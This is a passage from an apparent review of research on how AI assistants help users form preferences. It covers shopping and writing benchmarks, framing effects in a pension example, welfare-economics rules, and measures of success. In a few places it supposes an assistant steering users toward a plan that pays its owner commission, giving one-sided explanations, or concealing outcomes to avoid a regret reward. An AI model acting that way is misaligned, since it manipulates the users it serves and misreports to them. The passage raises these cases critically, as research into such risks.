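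The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and its two limits would miss some cases that matter here. By the end, Bob approves of having become a conspiracy theorist, so he passes the test of looking back, which judges influence from the same standpoint as the final-reward objective. A complete conversion could also leave him with little inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran want further protection against manipulation and false beliefs, which might rule out the conspiracy theories. It is harder to say what rule would cover the student who now prefers experiments, since that student believes nothing false and is happy with the result. Someone would also have to set the thresholds, which would determine how much influence is acceptable.

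## How can an assistant help a user who is still forming a preference?

An assistant that avoided all influence could do little for a first-time hiker choosing boots. The hiker can't say how deep the lugs should be without knowing what lugs do, and an assistant that explains this helps to shape the answer. Two systems from 2026 allow for this influence. Both start with a user who has views on only a few things, and assess the assistant by how much it helps the user form the rest.

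### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues call their model of such a user CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". Products differ in a set of features F, such as price, width and lug depth. At turn t the user has a view on only some of them, and this smaller set is the preference state, Sₜ. Most earlier models in effect set Sₜ equal to F from the start, so the user can answer any question. In CoPref the state starts small and grows:

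Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {features that the assistant's latest message unlocks}

The messages that help a user form a preference about a feature depend on what the user needs in order to judge it. Economists have long used this distinction to divide product features into search, experience and credence features.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Only to think about it | A question, an example or an explanation |
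| Experience | To see real options | An example |
| Credence | To learn something technical | An explanation |

The researchers give the example of a buyer who asks for hiking boots and specifies a size, price and colour. Suppose this buyer can say whether they need a wide boot when asked, has to see boots to know how high they should come up the ankle, and has never heard of lugs.

| Assistant's message | Features the buyer has a view on afterwards |
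|---|---|
| (Before the conversation) | Size, price, colour |
| Asks whether they need a wide fitting | Size, price, colour, width |
| Asks how deep the lugs should be | No change |
| Shows a low boot and a high one and points out the difference | The same four and ankle height |
| Explains that deep lugs grip in mud and shallow ones suit firm paths | The same five and lug depth |

The last message matters even if the assistant has already found the right boot. If its final list includes two boots that differ only in their lugs, a buyer with no view on lugs has to guess, and will pick the wrong one half the time.

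The standard calculation from the start of this subject gives the assistant no reason to explain anything. It assumes that the hiker can answer, so if deep and shallow lugs are equally likely to suit them, it predicts one bit of information from the plain question. In CoPref the hiker says "I'm not sure" in either case, and the question yields nothing. An explanation yields nothing by itself either, because the hiker doesn't have to reply to it. But if it enables three hikers in four to form a view, asking the question afterwards yields 0.75 bits on average. To see that value in advance, the assistant needs an answer model that depends on what the user knows as well as on what would suit them:

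P(y | u, Sₜ, q)

### Twenty-five people choosing a sweater

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people, who imagined buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Each of the ten rounds had a question about one feature, such as the neckline or the material. People could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help got it and then had another chance to answer.

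All 25 people asked for help at least once. Eleven asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, and the other 14 asked for only one kind. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everybody, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining. Requests for explanations did cluster around a few features, such as shoulder style.

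The study shows convincingly that people will ask for help if a form offers it, as yes/no questions do not. It is weaker evidence that the help worked. The researchers counted a preference as unlocked if the person wrote anything at all, so a non-attitude would have counted too. Nobody had to answer without help, so we don't know how many could have written something anyway. People also got the kind of help they had asked for, so the study can't show that an explanation would have failed where an example succeeded. The participants were mostly young, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

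### Shopping for somebody who knows little

CoShop is a benchmark in which CoPref users interact with an AI shopping agent. It has 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. Each user stands for a real customer, and their hidden target is the last item that customer bought, or the last one they rated at least four stars out of five. The clothes shoppers start with a view on about 4 of the 37 features that matter for their target, and the film viewers on fewer than 2 of about 88.

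In each session, the agent first talks to the user for up to five turns, asking at most 20 questions and showing at most 10 items. It then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and writes a report recommending five items. Finally, the user picks one, judging the five only on the features they have a view on by then. The session succeeds if the user picks the target, so the agent has to find the right item and make sure the user can recognize it. Saracay and colleagues call the success rate "team accuracy".

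| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The best result was 56%, on the clothes catalogue. Poor searching can't explain the low scores of the stronger models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the user's full preferences at the start, it found the target 94.3% of the time on average, compared with 27.6% when it worked with a CoPref user. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when a question could unlock every feature, and 27.7% when some features needed more than a question.

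GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, did best on films and books. It usually used all five turns, and its users ended up with views on more features than users of any other model. In 37% of conversations, GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns and began searching. In a fifth of its questions, it asked users to confirm something they had already said.

No model explained technical features without being asked, even though the prompt summarized the theory of the three kinds of feature, so the features that needed an explanation stayed locked. The models did show examples, but tended to describe them using features the user had already mentioned. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue raised its average accuracy from 36% to 46%. Such a large gain from a crude change suggests that an assistant could do much better just by pointing out what is different about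 each item it shows.

The scores probably understate what a question can achieve. Saracay and colleagues had no record of which features each customer understood, so they inferred it from past purchases. If a customer had chosen a value much more often than expected from the catalogue, they assumed the customer could be asked about that feature directly. If the customer had chosen it about as often as expected, the feature needed examples, and if less often, or if the value was rare, it needed an explanation. By this rule, only 14% of the clothes shoppers can say what they want to pay when asked, while 60% need to see examples first and 26% need a technical explanation of price. Every book buyer for whom the author's name matters needs an explanation of it. Real shoppers would have little trouble answering a question about price or author. The program that reads the agent's messages also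 correctly identified the features in the agent's questions only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have gone unrewarded.

All five models now have successors, which may well explain more and stop later. A later benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), can't show whether they do, because it tested no models newer than CoShop's. It does find the same weakness in a different set-up. Some of its simulated users have "triggered" preferences, which they reveal only after the agent mentions a particular feature. For example, a runner may want a carbon-fibre plate only after the agent has shown them shoes that have one. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied about 80% of ordinary unstated preferences but only about 23% of triggered ones. Scores on triggered preferences ranged from 9% to 30% across the five models tested. The 100 shopping tasks included only about 35 triggered preferences,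 so the differences between models mean little, but every model did much worse on these than on ordinary preferences. Telling the models to reason explicitly about what they didn't know about the user did not consistently help.

### A tree of intentions

CoShop tests assistants but doesn't train them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, built a simulated user that can both test and train assistants on open-ended work such as writing. They describe someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. When the assistant asks what tone they want, they can't say. They find a very emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. After several more turns, they realize they want an essay that reveals a lot but is emotionally restrained.

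DiscoverLLM represents this process as a tree. Each point on the tree is an intention, and the branches lead from general intentions to specific ones, for example from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". The user starts with a few general intentions, I₀, and can discover a specific one only after discovering the one above it. At each turn,

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {the next intentions down that the assistant's reply engages}

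An assistant engages a user's intention when it writes a draft that satisfies the intention or asks about it specifically. A user who knows only that they want a pet in their story can't answer "What kind of pet?", but they will recognize that they want a cat if the assistant writes one into the story or asks "Should it be a cat?"

Near misses also help, because people can work out what they want by seeing what they don't. Each intention has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative in a reply adds 0.25 to that reply's score. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A reply that offers a dog and a hamster scores 0.5, which falls short but lowers the threshold to 0.1. If the next reply offers a rabbit, it scores 0.25 and passes. The intention then becomes "emerging", so the user can hint at it but not name it. The threshold returns to 0.6, and the user needs more near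 misses or an actual cat to discover the intention fully.

The assistant's reward for each reply is

(number of newly discovered intentions) − min(0.001 × tokens over the limit, 1)

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and the limit was 250 for most of the training. A reply of 650 tokens that reveals two intentions earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a reply that reveals two intentions earns at least 1 however long it is. Like the tutor's differential rewards, the first part of the reward gives the assistant nothing for prolonging the conversation. It is also grounded, because the program checks every discovery against a tree that the developers already have.

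A language model built the trees from existing stories, articles and drawings by listing the requirements each one met, then making the list more and more general. People who checked a sample of 314 links between intentions agreed in about 86% of cases that the linked intentions were about the same aspect of the work. The training data came from two existing models that each replied to the simulated user at every turn, and the reply with the higher reward was marked as preferred.

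Kim and colleagues trained two small open models this way. The table shows the discovery scores for one of them, Qwen3-8B, over five-turn conversations.

| Version | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Untrained, with instructions to help the user explore | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| DiscoverLLM, with all stages of training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

The score leaves out intentions that either every model or no model discovered, so the differences look larger than they would on the full trees. Finished pieces also met more of the user's specific wishes, but scored only 1.7 to 3 points higher than those from the version with instructions. With the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, training helped with stories and drawings but made no difference to articles.

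In story conversations, the untrained model nearly always wrote a single draft and then revised it. Training only on good sample conversations overcorrected, so the model often kept offering options turn after turn. The best trained version offered several directions when the user was vague and developed one when the user reacted to it.

When instructed to explore, Llama mostly asked clarifying questions and discovered less than it had without the instructions. This is weak evidence that such questions are a poor way to help undecided users, because the result follows largely from the simulator's rules, under which users can't answer a question about an intention they haven't discovered. Kim and colleagues tried other language models in the role of the user and changed some of the rules, and the trained model kept a lead of about three to four points, though every variant still had a hidden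 tree. The trained model also came first in a more independent check, which used another team's simulator whose users know exactly what document they want. Learning to offer options therefore doesn't seem to have made it worse at helping people who have made up their minds.

### Seventy-five writers

Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants: the untrained Qwen model, the same model with instructions to help the user explore, or DiscoverLLM. Participants exchanged messages with the assistant for at least eight turns and then rated the experience from 1 to 10.

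| Assistant | Rated the interaction 8 or higher |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% |
| Untrained, with instructions | 72% |
| DiscoverLLM | 84% |

The percentages fit three groups of 25, which would mean that 21 people gave DiscoverLLM a high rating and 20 gave one to the untrained model. A difference of one person can't establish that the training helped. But people using DiscoverLLM were also more satisfied with their finished writing, and their satisfaction was high by the third turn, when the other groups' was still lower. The safest conclusion is that people liked DiscoverLLM at least as well as the untrained model and perhaps got to something they liked sooner.

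Participants' comments are hard to interpret. One wrote that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking", but they could have written this whether the assistant had found a wish they already had or made an attractive suggestion that they then adopted. Others found its options overwhelming, or complained that it removed an idea they had only asked it to adjust.

### When to ask and when to show

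*When and How to Ask* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that people often prefer general questions when a user's wishes are vague, whereas CoPref and DiscoverLLM both suggest that an assistant should show such users something concrete. The 328 participants were given eight scripted conversations with a recommender system, in which the user's wishes ranged from a vague idea to clear requirements. For each conversation, they chose between a question about attributes, such as what kind of films the user likes, and one about items, such as which of two films the user would prefer. Most chose attribute questions for the vague users. Item questions became more popular as the user's wishes became more specific, and eventually overtook attribute questions.

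Participants also judged how widely each kind of question would work.

| | Effective in all situations | In most | In only a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about attributes | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| Questions about items | 25% | 59% | 16% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that neither kind is enough by itself. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because at least three-quarters of people thought each kind would work in most or all situations.

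These results conflict with CoPref less than they first seem to. Nearly everyone can name a film genre they enjoy, so genre is a search feature, and the answer to an opening question about it rules out thousands of films. If the assistant offered two films before asking, both would probably be wrong. Once the easy features are settled, the user has to judge things like pace or mood, which are hard to describe but easy to recognize. The study's participants were also choosing what an assistant should say in someone else's conversation. They may have picked the question that seemed most natural, and the study didn't measure whether that question would have helped an undecided person decide.

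An assistant can combine items and attributes in one question, for instance by showing two films and asking whether the slower one appeals. When annotators labelled 2,063 turns from real conversations about films, they preferred this combination in 47% of cases, items alone in 29% and attributes alone in 24%. They agreed only moderately about which kind of question to use. On whether the assistant needed to ask anything at all, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three people reading the same conversation agree this little about when to ask, developers will struggle to give an assistant a reliable rule for it.

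For the boot buyer, the evidence favours asking first about size, price and use, then showing a few boots and pointing out how they differ, and explaining lugs before asking about them. Noticing when a question has failed matters more than the order. If the buyer says "I'm not sure", the assistant has reason to switch to an example or an explanation, since rewording the same question is unlikely to help.

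### Discovering a preference or constructing one

The title of Saracay and colleagues' paper says that agents should help users construct preferences. But each simulated shopper in CoShop has a target item from the start and prefers that item's value for every feature. The conversation determines whether the shopper comes to care about lug depth, for example, but not whether they then want deep or shallow lugs.

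We can state the difference precisely. Let v(f, h) be the preference that a person ends up with on feature f after conversation h. If they are discovering a preference, then

v(f, h) = v(f, h′)

for any two conversations h and h′ that both leave them with a view on f. If they are constructing it, as Slovic and others argue people often do, the two can differ. A buyer who first sees boots on a muddy hillside may come to want deep lugs, while the same buyer would have wanted shallow ones after seeing boots on a dry path. CoPref and DiscoverLLM both satisfy the equation by design. Kim and colleagues say so openly: "we model discovery rather than construction". Their assistant can bring out only what the user is already disposed to like.

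Both systems therefore drop less of the old approach than they seem to.

| Old assumption | CoPref | DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|
| The preference exists beforehand | Yes, as a target item, though the user is unaware of most of it | Yes, as a tree, though the user is unaware of most of it |
| Users answer truthfully | Yes, about features they have a view on | Yes, but vaguely until they discover an intention |
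| Errors are random | The rules include no errors in what users want | Chance affects only how soon users recognize an intention |
| The list of possibilities is complete | Every preference is a feature in the catalogue | Every intention comes from a finished piece of work |

The change is still worthwhile because a user who doesn't yet know that lug depth matters is a better model of a first-time hiker than one who can answer any question about boots. It also fits Simonson's idea of inherent preferences, and a preference about a feature like boot width may be almost entirely discovered rather than constructed.

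It fits less well when several outcomes would please the user equally. In DiscoverLLM, a simulated user whose tree contains a cat won't be satisfied with a dog, but a real writer may be delighted with a good story about a dog. The assistant therefore never trains with a user whose wishes it can change, so the reward can't teach it to notice when it is steering someone. CoPref has a similar problem because it doesn't check whether explanations are fair or accurate. Any explanation that mentions lug depth gives the simulated buyer the preference that matches the target, even if the explanation is one-sided or false. A misleading explanation could leave a real buyer with a confident preference for the wrong boot.

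To measure how much people construct their preferences, researchers could show the same examples in different random orders to people who say they aren't sure about a feature, then compare the preferences they form. If people are discovering preferences they already had, the groups should match. The sweater study didn't vary the order of its examples, and the writing study varied the assistant instead.

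### Do people take a preference back?

Neither model allows a user to withdraw a preference. Sₜ and Iₜ only ever grow. Yet a buyer who has learned to want deep lugs may then find out that they wear down quickly on roads, and stop wanting them. To represent this, the update would need a second term,

Sₜ₊₁ = (Sₜ ∪ Aₜ) \ Dₜ

where Aₜ contains the features on which the user forms a view at turn t, and Dₜ those on which they give one up. Both systems in effect leave Dₜ empty. Saracay and colleagues point out that this makes their users easier to work with than real ones, so the poor scores on CoShop are not a result of this simplification.

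Kim and colleagues checked how often it fails. They had a language model flag any of the writing study's 75 conversations in which the person seemed to go back on an earlier wish, and then examined each flagged case themselves. They found a genuine reversal in only four conversations (5.3%). One person first wanted fantasy and then a story grounded in reality, and another asked for free verse and then for rhyme.

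This is useful evidence that developers can ignore reversals in short writing sessions without doing much harm. With so few conversations, the true rate of reversals could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The count could also be too low, because the researchers examined only what the language model had flagged. They didn't count switches between options the assistant had offered, which is reasonable if the person was just browsing. They also wouldn't have counted people who lost interest in an idea without contradicting it.

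The sessions took about 15 minutes on average, and little depended on the result. Longer projects give people more time to change their minds. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, collected real sessions of people building web apps, games and the like with an AI agent. In their set of longer projects, the typical user sent 26 messages. No one has counted the reversals in those sessions, but a person who can try out a half-built app has many more chances to find that they don't like what they asked for.

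A low rate of reversals also doesn't show that people were discovering preferences they already had. Someone who forms a taste for free verse because the assistant's first draft used it, and then sticks to it, has constructed a preference and never reversed it. People who priced the unpleasant sounds likewise kept to their arbitrary starting point. The count of four measures only whether preferences last once formed. To find out where the preferences came from, the researchers would have needed to give similar people different first drafts.

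Other developers have begun to build simulated users who change their minds. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) generates histories in which users add, modify and delete preferences, and a deleted preference shows up as fading interest or outright rejection. *EvoArena* (2026) plans one to five successive changes to many of its users' preferences. These are better tests of whether an assistant can follow a user's changing preferences. But a script fixes the changes in advance, so nothing the assistant says can cause or prevent them.

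An assistant could also treat a newly formed preference more cautiously than an old one. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a survey of tools for people who create things with AI, current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from committed intentions, and they seldom track what came from the user and what came from the system. A shopping assistant could record that the buyer gave their size unprompted but started to want deep lugs only after the assistant's explanation. If no boot in the shop has both the right size and deep lugs, the assistant could then ask again about the lugs rather than the size.

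## What counts as success if there was no preference to find?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help choose between two pension plans. The steady plan pays £18,000 a year for life. The invested plan pays either £24,000 or £14,000 a year, with an even chance of each. The assistant can describe the plans in two ways.

| Description | What the user reads | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | £18,000 a year for certain, or an even chance of £24,000 or £14,000 | Invested plan |
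| Comparison | £18,000 a year for certain, or an even chance of £6,000 more than that or £4,000 less | Steady plan |

Both descriptions are true and complete, and anyone can work out one from the other. A simple rule reproduces both choices. The user values every pound equally, except that a pound described as a loss counts double, an effect psychologists call loss aversion. Nothing in the totals looks like a loss, so the invested plan wins with its average of £19,000. In the comparison, its value relative to the steady plan is

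(0.5 × 6,000) − (0.5 × 2 × 4,000) = −1,000

An assistant that gave the totals would record a preference for the invested plan, and one that gave the comparison would record the opposite. Neither record would be more accurate. This user has neither the true type that the tutor's grounded reward requires nor the target item that team accuracy in CoShop requires.

In medicine, too, the way preferences are measured can change the recommendation. *Making Better Decisions* (Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, 2005) describes a study of 63 men aged 55 to 75 who valued various states of health in two standard ways. They rated each state on a scale, and they said how many years of life they would give up to be perfectly healthy instead. Researchers then used the answers in a model that recommends either surgery or monitoring for prostate cancer. The two methods led to different recommendations for between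 21% and 52% of the men, depending on the assumed severity of the cancer. Only two men ranked the states of health in the same order under both methods.

### Keeping the rankings that never change

Welfare economics, the study of whether policies leave people better off, usually treats people's choices as the guide to what is good for them, so inconsistent choices are a problem for economists as well as for AI developers. *Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes using only the consistent part of a person's behaviour. Roughly, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The paper treats the wording and layout of a question as "ancillary conditions", which may affect a choice but shouldn't count when we judge whether it was good for the person.

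By this rule, neither pension plan ranks above the other. But the rule does give an answer if the steady plan pays enough. Call its yearly payment s. Given the totals, the user chooses the steady plan when s is above £19,000. Given the comparison, the relative value of the invested plan is

0.5 × (24,000 − s) − 0.5 × 2 × (s − 14,000) = 26,000 − 1.5s

which is negative when s is above about £17,333. A steady plan that paid £20,000 would therefore rank above the invested plan, and one that paid £17,000 would rank below it. Between £17,333 and £19,000 the user has no ranking for an assistant to find.

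These rankings can't form a circle as long as people always choose something. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each ranks below another available option. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any standard that settles more comparisons will sometimes rank what a person chose below something else they could have had.

The rule's weakness is that a single exception removes a ranking. If a user chose the steady plan under nine descriptions and the invested plan under a tenth, the rule would treat the plans as unranked. The more descriptions a developer tests, the fewer rankings will remain. Bernheim and Rangel suggest ignoring "suspect" choices, which are those people make when something impairs their ability to take in information or act on it. An assistant could ignore the answer of a user who mistook "£4,000 less"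 for a pension of £4,000. But our user understood both descriptions, so there is no suspect choice to ignore.

The rule also allows an assistant to steer users. The assistant would pass this test whichever plan it recommended, including the one that earned its owner a larger commission.

### Correcting the user's mistakes

Another approach is to work out what the user would choose if they made no mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) traces this idea, known as preference purification, through much of behavioural economics. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, argue in *Nudge* that people make bad decisions they would have avoided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this view, an assistant succeeds if it finds the choice the user would make with all four.

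Economists have turned this into a calculation. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed estimating how strongly biases such as loss aversion had affected the answers, and then recalculating the patient's choice with the biases removed. For the pension user, this means that a pound lost counts once instead of twice:

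(0.5 × 6,000) − (0.5 × 4,000) = +1,000

The purified preference is for the invested plan.

This approach is convincing when everyone agrees on what a mistake is. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs. Customers who pick a more expensive tariff have made a mistake because they would rather pay less. Similarly, if two pension plans paid identical benefits but one charged more, an assistant could safely call the more expensive plan worse.

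It is much less clear that loss aversion is a mistake. The user may have planned a life around £18,000 a year and dread having to live on less. In that case the comparison brought out something that matters to them and that the totals hid. Infante and colleagues make the same point about an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. It seems irrational to value the mug so differently in the two situations, but, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

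Infante and colleagues' main objection is that even someone who reasons without error may not have consistent preferences. Suppose Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but he still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and there may be no correct way to do that. If there isn't, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making a reasoning error. He could make himself consistent by adopting a fixed preference, but it would be arbitrary, and we would have no reason to think that Joe had it all along.

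They conclude that purification implicitly assumes an "inner rational agent", a part of Joe with complete and consistent preferences that his psychology prevents him from acting on. Economists who use the method don't explain how this inner agent would form its preferences. The pension user has the same difficulty as Joe. Perfect information would include the odds and the payments, which they already know, but not how much £4,000 less should matter compared with £6,000 more.

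Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well they reason. We can then ask which coherent set of preferences would suit Joe without claiming that part of him already holds it. This answers the psychological objection but doesn't help the pension assistant much, because the user would be equally coherent choosing the steady plan under both descriptions or the invested plan under both.

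### Judging the conversation instead of the choice

If no choice is the correct one, we can still assess whether the user reached their choice in a sensible way, without deciding what they should have wanted. Payne and colleagues call for a "building code" for measuring preferences, a set of guidelines that guard against common faults in how people construct them.

Payne and colleagues also argue that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. In the pension case, an assistant predicting what the user would pick on their employer's form should ask in the form's own words, even if they favour one plan. An assistant helping the user decide should show both descriptions.

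One fault they identify is that people may solve the wrong problem by overlooking objectives they would find critical on reflection, a point Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote. The pension user might compare yearly payments without considering what a surviving partner would receive. Johnson and colleagues add several principles for presenting risky choices. The table applies these ideas to the pension conversation.

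| Guideline | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Find the important objectives | Ask what the pension has to pay for, and for whom, before comparing plans |
| Express chances as frequencies | Write "50 people in 100 would get £14,000" instead of "a probability of 0.5" |
| Let people experience risk | Simulate one retirement after another and show the income in each |
| Show related decisions together | Add the state pension and savings to both plans |
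| Choose defaults carefully | Preselect a plan only if there is strong evidence that it suits most people |

To illustrate the advice about related decisions, Johnson and colleagues note that a habit with a 1% risk of death each year may seem acceptable, but the risk exceeds 25% over 30 years. As evidence about defaults, they describe an experiment in which people chose between two car insurance policies. When the policy with a full right to sue was the default, 53% of people chose it, compared with 23% when it wasn't.

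The Distribution Builder is a tool that applies several of these principles. The user drags 100 markers, each standing for one chance in 100, onto rows that represent retirement incomes from 0% to 200% of their current pay. A meter shows what the chosen pattern would cost at market prices, so raising the worst outcomes means giving up some of the best ones. The user can also watch the program draw outcomes at random. In *Choosing Outcomes Versus Choosing Products*, Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe report evidence that working adults' answers were reliable and had some power to predict their other responses. Reliability and predictive power can both be tested without assuming that a true preference existed beforehand. But answers could be reliable because the tool leads people to the same answer each time, as a fixed starting price would.

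There is little evidence that such rules lead to better decisions. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know many ways to change people's choices but much less about which of them leave people more satisfied. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tried to apply the building code by training people before they made the real judgement. The training was meant to reduce the prominence effect, the tendency to give too much weight to the most important feature when choosing. The final judgements seemed free of it, but the test involved only two people, both managers of oyster habitats.

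This is attractive for developers because they could score a transcript without knowing what the user wanted, for instance by checking whether the assistant gave both descriptions or explained the worst outcome. But the pension user might have an exemplary conversation and still change their mind whenever the description changes. The assistant could then point out the conflict and ask which choice they stand by. Bleichrodt and colleagues likewise recommend interviews in which people reconsider inconsistent answers.

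In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices between four gambles violated his own theory of rational choice. He rewrote the gambles as prizes on 100 numbered lottery tickets and saw that most of the tickets were irrelevant to his choices. An assistant could help users in the same way, but the layout it chose would influence how they resolved the conflict.

### Governing how preferences develop

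*Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran's proposal, covers more than a single conversation. Besides the limits on inner conflict and later dissatisfaction, it includes three other constraints on how an AI system may change a person.

One limits the size of the system's influence. If θₜ is the person's preference state at turn t, π the assistant's behaviour and π₀ some baseline for comparison, the influence at that turn is

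Δₜ = distance between the average θₜ under π and the average θₜ under π₀

Both Δₜ and its total over the conversation must stay below a threshold. Suppose we measure the pension user's preference by the probability that they would choose the invested plan. If this would be 50% after reading a neutral leaflet and 80% after talking to the assistant, the influence is 0.30. If the baseline is a good human adviser and the probability after talking to them would be 75%, the influence is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.10, the conversation fails when compared with the leaflet but passes when compared with the adviser. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, and suggest that in education it could be a human tutor.

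Comparing averages can also hide influence. Suppose the assistant picks one of the two descriptions at random. Half the time the user has a 90% probability of choosing the invested plan, and half the time a 10% probability. The average is 50%, the same as with the leaflet, so the measured influence is zero even though every conversation had a large effect. Developers could avoid this by comparing the full range of outcomes instead of the averages.

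Another limit is that the assistant must not, on average, make the factual beliefs that affect a user's preferences less accurate. For example, it should correct a user who thinks the invested plan could pay nothing. This would rule out much manipulation, but it gives no reason to choose between our two descriptions, because both are true.

The last proposal is that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open. This is the most useful of the three for the pension user. If their choice depends on how the options are described, the assistant could look for a plan that allows a switch later, or suggest waiting if the deadline permits. But flexibility means giving something up, and how much the user is willing to give up may also depend on the description.

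In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. They think preferences are not basic enough to be the starting point for describing people, learning about them or deciding what is good for them. They propose that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social role, negotiated by the people affected. We already judge human pension advisers partly by such standards. A good adviser discloses commissions, explains the risks and doesn't recommend a gamble to a client who couldn't afford to lose it.

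Standards like these give the assistant duties even when the user has no settled preference. They would also forbid it from exploiting the user's indecision to earn a commission, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule would allow. But they would not determine the final choice, because a conscientious adviser could recommend either of our two plans.

### Who decides which changes are good?

Each of these approaches needs someone to make a judgement that data about the user can't supply. Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires someone to decide which descriptions to test and which choices are suspect. Purification requires a list of mistakes, and Constructive Alignment requires a baseline and several thresholds. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined until someone specifies which changes in a person count as improvements.

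Developers are the most likely to make these judgements, since they write the prompts and rewards. They also have the clearest conflict of interest if they earn more from one plan than the other. A regulator or professional body would be more independent, but would have to set one rule for people with very different lives. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives raise the same difficulty over time, because each gives priority to the preferences of a different version of the person.

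Schools and public health campaigns also try to change what people want, and many people accept this. Kanwal and Tran give the examples of teaching fairness and tolerance and trying to reduce smoking. They point out that leaving people's preferences alone isn't always respectful, since addiction or discrimination may already have shaped those preferences. Efforts like these have more public support than deciding how much a pensioner should fear losses.

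The alternative is to let users decide. The assistant could tell the pension user that their choice depends on how the plans are described, and ask whether they want to take the safer plan, think about it for a week or talk to someone else. Their answer might depend on the wording too, so this doesn't remove the problem, but it does tell them about an influence they could not have discovered from a single description.

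### Measures that need no prior preference

Developers can still compare assistants by what happens during and after the conversation. Each measure in the table would work for a user who had no preference at the start.

| Measure | Test in the pension case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across wordings | Does the user rank the plans the same way under both descriptions? | Whether an earlier question fixed both answers |
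| Understanding | Can the user state the worst outcome of each plan? | Whether the user can weigh the outcomes against each other |
| Endorsement after a delay | Six months later, would the user make the same choice again? | Whether they would have endorsed the other plan just as strongly |
| Regret | Does the user wish they had chosen the other plan? | Whether a bad result came from a bad decision or bad luck |

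Agreement across wordings is the easiest to measure, but chance inflates it, as it did in Converse's interviews. A rate of 80% may mean that only 60% of users have a firm ranking. Developers also have to ask each user twice, because comparing two groups who see different descriptions can miss changes that cancel out, as it could in the study by Li and colleagues. An assistant can raise its score by comparing the invested plan with an obviously worse one, since nearly everybody will rank those consistently. The anchoring experiments suggest that agreement is weak evidence if both answers follow the same opening remark, such as "Most people want at least £18,000".

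Endorsement after a delay avoids some of this, because the user has had time to forget the assistant's wording. However, people tend to value an option more once they have chosen it. According to the research Kanwal and Tran review, this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as the pension user's was. If 90% of users endorse the steady plan after choosing it, and 90% of similar users endorse the invested plan after choosing that, a developer can't use the measure to decide which plan to recommend. General questions about happiness don't solve this either, because, as Infante and colleagues note, people's ratings of their own lives depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

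Regret has a more serious flaw as a training reward. Half the people who choose the invested plan will get £14,000 a year, and many of them will wish they had taken the steady plan. People who choose the steady plan may miss out on an extra £6,000, but they will regret it only if they find out. An assistant rewarded for avoiding regret would therefore tend to recommend the steady plan and never mention how the other one had performed. The regret would also come decades too late to use in training. Developers could instead count how many users cancel within the first few weeks, but that would mostly measure second thoughts people had before anyone knew how either plan had turned out.

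Random assignment makes all four measures more informative. A pension provider could have its assistant present the totals first to a randomly chosen half of its users and the comparison first to the other half, then show everyone both descriptions before they choose. If the groups still answered a neutral question differently six months later, the provider could measure the opening description's lasting effect, but it would not know which group had chosen better.
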